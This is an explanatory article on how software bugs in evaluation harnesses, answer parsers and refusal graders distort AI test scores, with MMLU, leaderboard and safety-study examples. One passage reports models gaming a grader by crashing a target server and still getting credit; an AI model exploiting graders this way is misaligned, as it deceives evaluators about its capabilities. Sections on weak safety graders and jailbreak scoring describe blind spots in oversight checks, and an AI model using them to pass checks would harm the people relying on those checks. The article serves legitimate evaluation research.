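# Software errors in AI evaluation and interpretability tools, and the false safety assurance they cause

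## How a test result is produced and where software errors enter

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Most current evaluations concern large language models, programs that continue a text piece by piece and, with suitable software around them, can also run commands, write code or browse the web. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and outside bodies use them to check developers' claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts these claims into three kinds: that a model has a certain capability, that a safeguard withstands attack, or that one model outperforms another.

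Each claim rests on a number computed by an evaluation harness, a program that feeds test items to a model, collects the replies and calculates a score. Many harness bugs do little lasting damage, because the program stops with an error message and somebody fixes it. The dangerous ones change the score without stopping the program. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, sorted 16,560 problem reports from 57 open-source harnesses by cause and attributed 8.3% to code that runs but computes a wrong result. Among reports about the scoring stage, the share was 25.9%. These figures cover only problems that users noticed and reported, so they may miss errors that produce believable scores.

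### One item, from file to score

In a hypothetical item from a test of hacking ability, the model has to break into a small server through a planted weakness and report the "flag", a secret string stored in a file on the server.

A test item starts as task data. In the command-line test Terminal-Bench, a task contains an instruction, an environment to work in, a known-correct solution, grading code, and limits on processor, memory and time (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, *Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). A typical error at this stage is loading code that assumes a particular data layout. Zhao and colleagues describe one in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used harness from the research group EleutherAI. Its code for BBQ, a test of social bias, hard-coded the positions of the "unknown" answers. On a dataset with a different arrangement, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without an error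 message.

Next the harness builds the prompt. It puts the instruction into standard wording and, for a model trained to hold conversations, wraps the result in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who is speaking. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes.) The usual mistake is to omit the template, which gives the model text in a form its conversational training did not use. *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting*, from lm-evaluation-harness, lists the template as the first thing to check when a conversational model scores lower than expected.

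Tokenization then turns the prompt into numbers, one per token. Some tokenizers automatically add a marker for the beginning of the text. If the chat template has already added one, the model receives two. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a standard library for running open models, warns that such duplicates hurt performance.

The numbers go to the serving software, which runs the model on graphics processors. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. In one case, vLLM misapplied sliding-window attention, a technique that limits how much of the earlier text a layer uses. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, dropped by nearly 30%. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses because the program gave no warning and the replies looked plausible. Evaluators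 who rent access to a model depend on someone else's serving software, where faults are harder to see. When the research group Epoch AI ran the same open models through several providers for *Why benchmarking is hard*, some returned empty replies or replies that broke off before the length limit.

The hacking item needs more than one reply, so the model runs in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a sandbox, an isolated computer, and returns the output. The sandbox may have too little memory or disk space for the task, in which case a model can fail without making a mistake. Buchanan and colleagues found that in some Terminal-Bench tasks, the known-correct solution, the grading code or the model's own attempt reached one of these limits.

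The parser extracts the final answer from the model's reply, often with a regular expression, which describes the form the answer should take. If the pattern matches only a flag in plain type on the last line and the model puts the flag in bold, the parser finds nothing and passes on a solved item as unanswered. lm-evaluation-harness lists this kind of mismatch among the causes of strange scores. It also lists a quoting error in the settings file. A user who wants the reply to end at a line break has to write the line-break code in double quotes, because single quotes turn it into a literal backslash and the letter n. With single quotes, the reply runs past its intended end, and the parser has to handle the extra text.

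The grader decides whether the answer or action counts as a success. For a flag, it only compares two strings. Other tests use a formula, a test program, a person or a second language model. Zhao and colleagues cite an error in a Hugging Face library's formula for scoring image tests. The formula should have divided the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area the two regions cover. The code divided by the area of the true region alone, so it did not penalize predictions that extended far outside that region. The scores looked reasonable until a user checked them against another implementation.

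Aggregation combines the items into one score, which depends on how the harness handles items that crashed. If 100 attempts give 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 crashes, the success rate is 0.40 when crashes count as failures and 0.50 when they are excluded. Inspect, the harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports both policies. As UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains, a run that tolerates crashes leaves the affected items unscored, unless the user switches on an option that scores them on whatever state they had reached. Either policy can be right for a given test, but it is an error to apply one without realising it, for instance when a provider's "too many requests" message is counted as a wrong answer. By default, Inspect does not treat a refusal as an error and scores the item on what the model had produced, so a capability test can count a blocked attempt as an inability.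 Retrying crashed items can also bias the result, because if only certain inputs trigger the crash, those inputs get extra attempts.

Interpretability tools read or change values inside the model. Activation patching, for example, copies internal values from one run into another to see which parts of the model cause a behavior. Unlike a harness bug, which distorts a score, a bug in such a tool distorts an explanation of how the model works.

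### What counts as a software error

A software error is a fault in code, settings or data handling that makes a test compute something other than what its designers intended, and that they would fix if they saw it. A badly chosen test is a different problem. For example, a multiple-choice quiz on virology may be a poor measure of whether a model could help someone grow a virus, and debugging the quiz would not change that. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction between the validity of a benchmark, meaning whether it measures the intended thing, and the reliability of the harness that runs it.

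Chance also affects scores. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, under various prompts and settings, and the averages ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a spread of that size is weak evidence of any real difference. Tests of agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools, are also noisy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks and found that a score based on one run per task varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used. More questions and more runs reduce this uncertainty, but they don't correct a bug, so the average becomes a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

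Models can also exploit the grader. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes models that were supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server but crashed the server instead and still got credit. According to NIST, the US standards agency to which the center belongs, what matters for the measurement is whether the solution departs from the evaluator's intent. Whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule is a separate question.

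None of these distinctions is sharp. A grader that gives credit for a crashed server has a flaw that its designers would presumably fix if they noticed it, so the same event is both an exploit and a software error. In one Terminal-Bench task, the grading code required the model to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, but the instruction did not mention this. The fault could be called an overstrict grader or an incomplete instruction; Buchanan and colleagues report that the repair was to state the requirement in the instruction. About 19% of the silent serving errors that Gu and colleagues classified came from limited numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) found in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* that changing the serving program can alter benchmark scores significantly even with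 random sampling switched off, and this can happen without a bug in either program. OpenAI also counts it as a measurement failure when a harness or budget avoidably keeps a model from showing what it could do, though such a harness may run exactly as its programmers intended.

### How marking errors change a score

At whatever stage an error enters, if it changes the verdict on an item it does so in one of two ways. It turns a real success into a recorded failure, or a real failure into a recorded success. Let *p* be the true success rate, the one a correct pipeline would report. Let *m* be the share of real successes that the pipeline marks as failures, and *w* the share of real failures that it marks as successes. Then

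observed success rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

The first term is the real successes that survive, the second the failures that slip in among them.

Suppose the hacking test has a danger threshold of 0.30, and a model that succeeds more often than that gets extra safeguards before release. The model's true success rate is 0.40. The parser misses 45% of correct flags and never accepts a wrong one, so *p* = 0.40, *m* = 0.45 and *w* = 0. Out of 100 attempts, the model solves 40, but the parser misses 18 of those, so the report shows 22. Because the observed rate of 0.22 is below the threshold, the model is released without the extra safeguards. A less faulty parser could cause the same mistake, since at a true rate of 0.40, any *m* above 0.25 brings the observed rate below the threshold.

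Epidemiologists have long used this formula to correct the measured share of sick people for a diagnostic test's errors, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the law of total probability. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as graders. In that paper's terms, 1 − *m* is the grader's sensitivity and 1 − *w* its specificity. The observed rate minus *p* is *w* − *p*(*m* + *w*), so the score is too high when *p* is below *w*/(*m* + *w*) and too low when *p* is above it. For a grader with *w* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.1, this threshold is 0.75.

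The rate of a rare behavior is therefore easy to overstate. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of trials and the grader wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is about 6%, and most of the flagged trials were harmless.

Anyone who knows *m* and *w* can run the formula backwards:

*p* = (observed rate − *w*) / (1 − *m* − *w*)

With the numbers from the hacking test, this gives 0.22/0.55 = 0.40, the true rate. The correction breaks down when *m* + *w* = 1, because the observed rate then equals *w* whatever the model does. Lee and colleagues estimate the two error rates from a sample of items that people have also graded. This is a sound remedy for a known grader with stable error rates. A bug is harder to correct for, because nobody has measured the effect of a fault they don't suspect, and because *m* may differ between models. For example, the parser that misses bold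 type penalizes only models that write in bold.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automatic grader for agents that handle transactions, and shows how little a low score can mean. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. With a sensitivity that low, a reported defect rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate between 29% and 56%. This range is a rough illustration, because it rests on assumed values for the specificity and on a sensitivity measured for patterns of defects instead of single turns of conversation. Without independent human grading, even a reported rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate.

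### False assurance and false alarm

False assurance is a result that makes a system look safer, or less capable of harm, than it is, and a false alarm is the opposite. Which of the two an error produces depends on both the formula and what "success" means in that test.

| Test | What counts as a success | Real success marked as failure | Real failure marked as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The model completes a harmful task | False assurance | False alarm |
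| Misuse, counted by refusals | The model refuses a harmful request | False alarm | False assurance |
| Misuse, counted by attacks | A harmful request gets real help | False assurance | False alarm |

Garbled replies show how an error at one stage of a test can distort the result at another. A garbled reply is neither a refusal nor help, so a grader with only those two categories will misclassify it. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests and would help with the other 30, but a serving bug turns 20 of those 30 replies into nonsense. If the grader counts nonsense as a refusal, the measured refusal rate is 90%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* when they sent requests in disguised characters to four small open models. Some replies only quoted the disguised text back, and the grader scored them as refusals. Under the grading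 instructions in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a garbled or irrelevant reply instead counts as a non-refusal unless it clearly refuses, so a reader who takes every non-refusal for harmful help will overestimate the danger.

Zhang and colleagues found twelve defects in their own measurement setup and in common practice. Six inflated apparent safety, and one clearly understated it. In that case, a grader meant to detect successful attacks flagged 61% to 70% of the replies to harmless, undisguised requests, which contained no attack. Twelve defects from one project are too few to establish a general ratio, but Zhang and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the imbalance. A broken safety test tends to show no successful attacks, and that result gives nobody a reason to look for a bug.

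## Three implementations of the MMLU benchmark

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four lettered options, one of them correct, so guessing earns about 25%. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, released the test in 2020 with scoring code.

In early 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* that the models scored 35.1%, 46.9%, 57.8% and 63.4% on MMLU, from smallest to largest. A few months later the largest, LLaMA-65B, scored only 48.8% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, which used EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. It ranked below Falcon-40B, a smaller model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. According to Analytics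 India Magazine, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy publicly questioned the ranking, and another researcher, Yao Fu, ran a separate test in which LLaMA scored higher.

Users had also noticed the gap. In a forum thread titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one reran the test in HELM, Stanford University's harness, and got roughly the published result. Another replied that the absolute number hardly mattered, because every model got the same prompt and the models' ranking would stay the same. To settle the question, Hugging Face ran eight models through the Berkeley code, HELM and the EleutherAI harness, and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* in June 2023.

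### Prompts and scoring rules

All three implementations put five solved examples before each question and ended the prompt with "Answer:". The original prompt opened with a line naming the subject, followed by the question and the lettered options. HELM kept that line and added the word "Question:". The EleutherAI harness dropped the subject line and added both "Question:" and "Choices:".

The scoring rules differed more. After reading a prompt, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The original code looked up the probabilities of A, B, C and D and took the highest, however unlikely all four were. HELM took the most likely token in the whole vocabulary and checked whether it was the right letter. The EleutherAI harness instead calculated how probable each option's full answer was as a continuation of the prompt. EleutherAI's *multiple choice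 normalization* gives the formula:

score of an option = Σ log P(token | prompt and the option's earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the option's tokens. Each extra token multiplies the probability by at most one, so the rule favors short options. The harness therefore also reported a version that divides the sum by the option's length in bytes. Dividing by the number of tokens would also correct for length, but the result would depend on how each model's tokenizer splits text.

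Accounts differ on what the "full answer" contained. Hugging Face describes it as the letter followed by the text, while a forum reply from the harness developers' side describes it as the text alone. The second account fits the results better, because a model that has already produced a letter can copy the rest from the prompt with little uncertainty. Scoring the letter and text together should therefore give nearly the same choice as scoring the letter alone.

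A made-up example shows how the rules can give different results for the same model. The model is asked why ice floats. Option B, "It is less dense than liquid water", is correct, and option C is "Surface tension". Options A and D are improbable under every rule. After "Answer:", the most likely next token is "The", with probability 0.35. The letter B has probability 0.25 and C has 0.12.

- The original code compares only the letters, picks B and marks the item right.
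- HELM finds "The" where it needs a letter and marks the item wrong.
- The harness compares the texts. Suppose "It" has probability 0.08 and each of the six words after it 0.7, which gives B about 0.009. If "Surface" has 0.03 and "tension" then has 0.9, C gets 0.027. The harness picks C and marks the item wrong.

Correcting for length would reverse the last verdict, since the geometric mean per word is 0.51 for B and 0.16 for C.

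### Scores and rankings

Hugging Face obtained these scores, in percent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
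| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Scores from the original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points, and the two agree on the top five, presumably because models given five examples to imitate seldom begin with a stray word like "The". The harness ranks the models differently, moving Falcon-40B from third place to first and Falcon-7B above LLaMA-7B.

The harness also narrowed the spread of scores. LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower than with the original code, while GPT-NeoX-20B, an older EleutherAI model, scored 7.1 points higher. GPT-NeoX-20B probably gained because some models cannot connect an option with its letter but still assign the right text a higher probability than the wrong ones. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop the harness, report an extreme case in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. On ARC-Easy, a set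 of school science questions, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% when the harness compared answer texts and 26.5%, about chance, when the model had to pick a letter from a list. They attribute the low score to a failure to follow the format. They add that if letters had been the only customary method, researchers might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless.

If the questions had covered hazardous knowledge and extra safeguards had been required at a score of 55%, LLaMA-65B's score would have triggered them under two implementations but not the third.

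The LLaMA paper seems to have mixed scoring rules. Touvron and colleagues list GPT-NeoX-20B at 33.6%, close to the EleutherAI harness's 33.3% and far from the original code's 26.2%. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) says the model's developers used the harness, so the LLaMA team may have copied a harness score into a table of scores from the original code. This would have made LLaMA-7B's lead over GPT-NeoX-20B look like 1.5 points when it was about 9.

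Only part of the 2023 discrepancy was strictly a software error. The harness developers had chosen to score the answer text because that was closer to usual practice in language research. Their side replied in the forum thread that the choice shouldn't matter, and that if it did, this condemned the benchmarks. But there was also a bug in how the harness converted the prompt and the answer into tokens. Users in a second thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, identified it and estimated that it lowered the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average. The harness community fixed the bug and changed the MMLU rule to match the original code. LLaMA-65B then scored 63.7%, above Falcon-40B's conversational version, and Hugging Face corrected the leaderboard.

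Agreement on one rule did not last. Many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal token probabilities, so Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, had 25 models write the answer letter as text. All eight closed models scored below their developers' figures, by 1.4 to 5.0 points, whereas 13 of the 17 open models scored above theirs. Anthropic's Claude 3 replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter. Feinn (2024), in *Challenges in Reproducing LLM Evaluation Results*, tried several prompts and scoring methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and got no higher than 68.3%, against a published 73.0%. The averaging method can also differ, and Biderman and colleagues note that weighting all 57 subjects equally, instead of all questions, moves the result by several points. The harness described in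 the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) combines two of the 2023 rules. It takes the most likely token, strips any spaces and, if the result is not a valid letter, compares A to D instead.

### The space before the letter

Stripping spaces matters because a tokenizer usually joins a space to the word after it. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a space in front, is token 423. The model learns a separate probability for each, and a harness has to look up the right one. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the natural next token is " D". If the prompt ends in "Answer: ", the space is already there, so the harness looks up "D". The two prompts look identical on the page, but the second splits the text in a way the tokenizer normally would not, so such sequences were probably rare in training.

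*Mind the Gap* (2025) measures the effect on 15 open models and six multiple-choice tests, without random sampling. On MMLU without solved examples, every model scored 0.1 to 2.5 points higher when the space and the letter formed one token, and the gains were statistically significant for all but two models. They were large enough to change which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the bare letter, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the joined token. On one of the other tests, Qwen gained 11.7 points.

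A variation with numbered options supports this explanation. Llama's tokenizer treats a space and a digit as separate tokens, so both versions of the prompt end in the same token, and the scores were identical. The effect also shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant, when Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering. This method avoids most of the spacing problem, but evaluators then have to find the answer in a longer text.

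### Later faults on the leaderboard

Hugging Face ran into this problem in late 2023, when it added DROP to the leaderboard. DROP asks a model to read a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, and their scores had little relation to their results on other tests. *Open LLM Leaderboard*, Hugging Face's post on the investigation, identifies two faults.

The first error was in the code that put numbers into a standard form. It changed the reference answer "10" to "10.0" but left a model's "10" unchanged if a line break followed, so the two no longer matched. The second error was using a full stop as the signal to end a reply. A model that started to write 12.25 was cut off at 12, and no model received credit for a decimal answer. Other replies ran too long because good models tended to imitate the solved examples by giving the answer and then starting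 a new passage, and the harness kept everything up to the first full stop. DROP's F1 score combines the share of the reply's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that are in the reply, so a correct one-word answer followed by eight surplus words gets 0.2 instead of 1.

These faults pushed strong models such as Falcon-180B down the DROP ranking. When Hugging Face cut the stored replies at the first line break and scored them again, the new scores were consistent with the models' overall performance. This fix was approximate because it could not restore the missing decimals, and a proper correction would have required rerunning more than half the examples. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. The harness had followed the official DROP code very closely, so comparing the two would not have exposed the inherited faults.

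Mathematics scores had a similar problem. The parser for MATH-Hard, the leaderboard's hardest mathematics test, with 1,324 problems, accepted an answer only inside a fixed closing sentence, so it missed answers that a model had put in a box, the usual notation in mathematical typesetting. Even when it extracted an answer, the software could not read some intervals and matrices, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. Hugging Face's staff became suspicious when Qwen models scored far below their developers' figures. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how they replaced the parser with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard.

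On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. The gains were very uneven because the old parser penalized particular ways of writing answers. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, and Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. In the overall ranking, which averages several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more. Deducting points for ignoring the required format is fair in a test of following instructions, but this test was supposed to measure mathematics.

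### Extracting answers from free text

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared human reading with three automatic ways of extracting a model's answer. These were letter probabilities, regular expressions, and xFinder, a pair of language models trained to extract answers. Eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from a corrected subset of MMLU, and people identified the intended answer in 1,000 of the replies. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When the prompt fixed the answer format, all three methods scored at least 94 for agreement with the human readers. When the models reasoned first, regular expressions fell to 84.3 and the larger xFinder model to 89.7, while the human readers still agreed with one another at 97.0.

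The choice of extraction method also affected whether written reasoning seemed to improve scores. When regular expressions extracted the answers, the average score was 57.6% with written reasoning and 57.7% with a fixed answer format, so reasoning seemed useless. When xFinder extracted them, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%. The regular expressions had found no answer in 8.2% of the replies with written reasoning.

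xFinder makes errors in the other direction. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another, which human readers count as having no valid answer. The larger xFinder model recognized 1.9% of them. In a further experiment, the replies did not commit to any option, yet xFinder often supplied one. On two of the tests, up to 89.9% of the larger model's supplied answers were correct, which suggests that it was solving the questions itself. A model under test could then get credit for knowledge that belongs to the extractor.

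## Answer parsers and automatic graders in safety tests

In October and November 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B and compared results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each team showed the model eight solved examples and had it write out its reasoning before the answer. The US and Singapore teams even used the same eight examples. The three scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belong, described the exercise in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

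To find the cause, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. Their programs extracted answers differently and set different limits on how many tokens the model could write. Either difference can make a score too low. For example, if a reply reaches the limit mid-calculation, a parser that takes the last number in the text will pick up an intermediate result instead of a final answer. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK.

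Assuming Singapore's first setup never accepted a wrong answer, it marked about 6.5% of the correct answers as wrong. These made up 62% of the failures it recorded (6.3 of 10.1 percentage points). Anyone studying the failed items to learn what arithmetic the model gets wrong would mostly have been looking at software errors.

The teams' scores on SQuAD 2.0 also differed, but this time because the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The test consists of questions about passages, including some questions that the passages don't answer. The US team asked the model to write out its reasoning and spent extra time on detailed instructions, while the other two gave basic ones. The F1 scores were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. Each score is a fair measurement of the model under one prompt, so there was no bug to fix. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes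 suggests reporting the range of scores across prompts.

In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), David Gringras, a doctor studying public health at Harvard, thought the GSM8K discrepancy deserved more alarm than it got. If three laboratories got different results from the same blood sample because of unstandardized parsing, he argued, that would trigger an investigation into every result from that assay. The criticism is a little harsh, since the institutes ran the pilot to find such differences and fixed this one within weeks. But they could find it only because they had three scores to compare, which a team working alone does not have.

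### Answer extraction in a safety study

The pilot used tests of general ability. To find out how far safety scores depend on test conditions, Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 62,808 replies from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models took four tests:

- BBQ, the test of social bias.
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.
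- A set of questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed.
- A mix of two tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound alarming.

Each model answered both directly and inside three scaffolds. A later revision of the paper excludes 2,696 faulty or missing records and analyzes the other 60,112.

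One parser error occurred in a side test of three agent frameworks, which are software packages for building scaffolds. The control questions had no safety content. They asked for facts about AI and offered two lettered options. On these questions, models running in CrewAI scored 48 points higher than models running in OpenAI's Agents SDK.

Most of that gap came from one line of code. When the parser found no clearly marked answer, it fell back on a regular expression that accepted any standalone capital letter. Replies in OpenAI's framework averaged 765 characters and often opened with phrases like "I can determine that", so the parser recorded the pronoun "I" as the answer and marked the item wrong. Replies in CrewAI were typically a single letter, which the parser read correctly. Gringras restricted the pattern to the letters A to E, which shrank the gap to 15 points, and attributes the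 rest to the formatting of the replies. With the repaired pattern, the parser could still record the "A" in "A transformer is a neural network" as an answer.

The bug affected a control in a side test, so no safety conclusion depended on it. The main study's parser accepted only letters that were among the options. Gringras wrote the faulty parser later and under more time pressure. But the same line of code in a test of hazardous knowledge would have produced false assurance about any model that answers in full sentences. The wrong scores looked normal, and the study's specification curve, which repeats the analysis under many defensible choices, did not reveal the fault. Gringras found it by reading replies next to their scores.

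The same side test produced a false alarm on BBQ. BBQ's data files store the answer options in a separate field, and the code that loaded them left that field out of the prompt, so the models answered open questions without seeing the options. Some BBQ passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, and the unbiased choice is then an option such as "Not answerable". Across four models and three frameworks, the models chose that option 0% of the time, which made it look as if the frameworks greatly amplified bias.

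A parser that accepts only valid letters still needs a rule for choosing between them when a reply contains several. Llama 4 Maverick tends to reason at length before answering and can name several options as it does so. Gringras's main parser took the last valid answer in the reply instead of the first, which raised Llama 4's measured accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0% and made little difference to the other models.

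Some replies remained unreadable, and how a study counts them can reverse a result. On the multiple-choice tests, the ReAct scaffold, which has the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score by 1.6 points when unreadable replies counted as unsafe and raised it by 0.6 points when the analysis left them out. Counting them as unsafe makes sense for measuring how often the whole system works, but it is a poor measure of the model's inclination to behave safely.

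### The scaffold that dropped the answer options

A scaffold called map-reduce had the largest effect in the study. Under map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, separate calls to the same model (known as workers) answer one each, and a final call combines their answers. Across the four tests, the share of safe replies was 75.9% when models answered directly and 68.6% under map-reduce, or about one extra failure in every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds each lowered the score by less than one percentage point. On TruthfulQA alone, map-reduce lowered the score from 83.5% to 64.2%.

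This result seems to show that splitting up a task undermines a model's safety training. To see what was happening, Gringras recorded the text that reached the model at each step in 450 runs. Half of the questions that entered map-reduce contained lettered options. The options appeared in 0 of the 150 prompts that reached the first worker, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third. The workers were answering open questions, and the final call had to fit their answers to options the workers had not seen.

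Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions, half from TruthfulQA and half from BBQ, on five models. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
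| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Together, the models lost 173 answers under map-reduce and regained 103 of them. Opus regained almost all of its lost answers, while Llama 4 regained none. A small comparison with LangChain, a ready-made framework whose version of map-reduce also shows workers the original question, supports the same conclusion. On the same 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 4 points with LangChain's version and by 28 with Gringras's.

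The first version of the paper attributed 40% to 89% of the loss to the change of format. The revision withdraws this estimate because restoring the options also changed the workers' prompts in other ways, such as by adding an instruction to consider the options. Much of the loss was still clearly unrelated to the models' values.

It is debatable whether this was a software error. The scaffold ran as written, and a company that deployed it would also get worse answers whenever a worker lacked something it needed, so for that company the 7-point loss is a real property of the product. The loss becomes an error when someone treats it as a measurement of the model. A tester who wanted to measure the model would restore the options after finding them missing.

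### Refusals detected by keyword

Multiple-choice tests have an answer key, but the grader in a refusal test has to interpret free text. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This counts a reply as a refusal even if it apologizes and then helps. It can also miss a refusal that explains at length why the request is dangerous, because the reply may contain none of the listed phrases or may discuss the subject in enough detail to look like partial help.

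An early version of Gringras's paper used such a detector, although the plan Gringras registered before collecting data called for a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the grader. When Gemini graded the same 11,622 replies, its agreement with the keyword detector was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The detector tended to misclassify long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance. According to the revised paper, the detector would have created, reversed or overstated four findings. The earlier post gives the number as five.

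Comparisons between scaffolds are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because a scaffold changes how much a model writes. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests with or without a scaffold, but the detector misses 2% of its short refusals and 12% of the longer ones it writes inside the scaffold. The measured refusal rates are then 88.2% and 79.2%, so the scaffold appears to lower the refusal rate by 9 points when it has no effect. If the detector missed the same share of refusals in both conditions, the two measured rates would be too low but equal.

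In another part of the study, Gringras checked whether workers in a map-reduce scaffold gave away harmful information when they saw only a fragment of a harmful request. An automatic rule flagged 160 of 407 worker replies, or 39.3%. A language model then graded the flagged replies and confirmed 18 as leaks, or 4.4% of all replies. All 47 flagged replies from GPT-5.2 consisted of reasoning about how to respond to the request. The 4.4% figure is a lower bound because the language model did not grade the 247 unflagged replies.

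Some tests combine harmful and harmless requests in one score, which can hide a faulty detector. Gringras's mix of XSTest and OR-Bench contains 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 that it should answer. A hypothetical model that refuses 110 of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 115 of the harmless ones handles 370 of the 500 correctly, or 74.0%. If the detector mistakes a fifth of all refusals for compliance, the model loses credit for 22 correct refusals and gains credit for 23 wrong ones. Its score becomes 74.2%, while its measured refusal rate on harmful requests drops from 88% to 70%. A combined score can also hide real changes in behavior. Map-reduce raised the average score on this mix by 8.4 points, even though Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

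Keyword lists are even less reliable outside English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided direct rejections, which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, some replies steered the user toward a legal alternative or advised against the plan without declining. A translated list of English refusal phrases would miss many of these replies.

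Tests of attacks on safeguards have often made the opposite error by counting any reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several automatic graders with human ratings and found that many overstated how well attacks worked. A model could agree to a forbidden request and then produce something vague or useless, partly because attacks that got past its safety training also tended to make it less capable. The paper's own grader, StrongREJECT, gives refusals a score of zero and scores other replies by how specific and convincing they are. The older graders made models seem less safe than they were and could also mislead anyone choosing which attacks to defend against.

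### Language models as graders

Most of these problems come from matching words without regard to meaning, so a language model is usually a better grader. The safety institutes' multilingual exercise, led by Singapore, examined how much better. It tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. A third model, from a different family to avoid favoritism, judged whether each reply was acceptable, and then people fluent in the language did the same.

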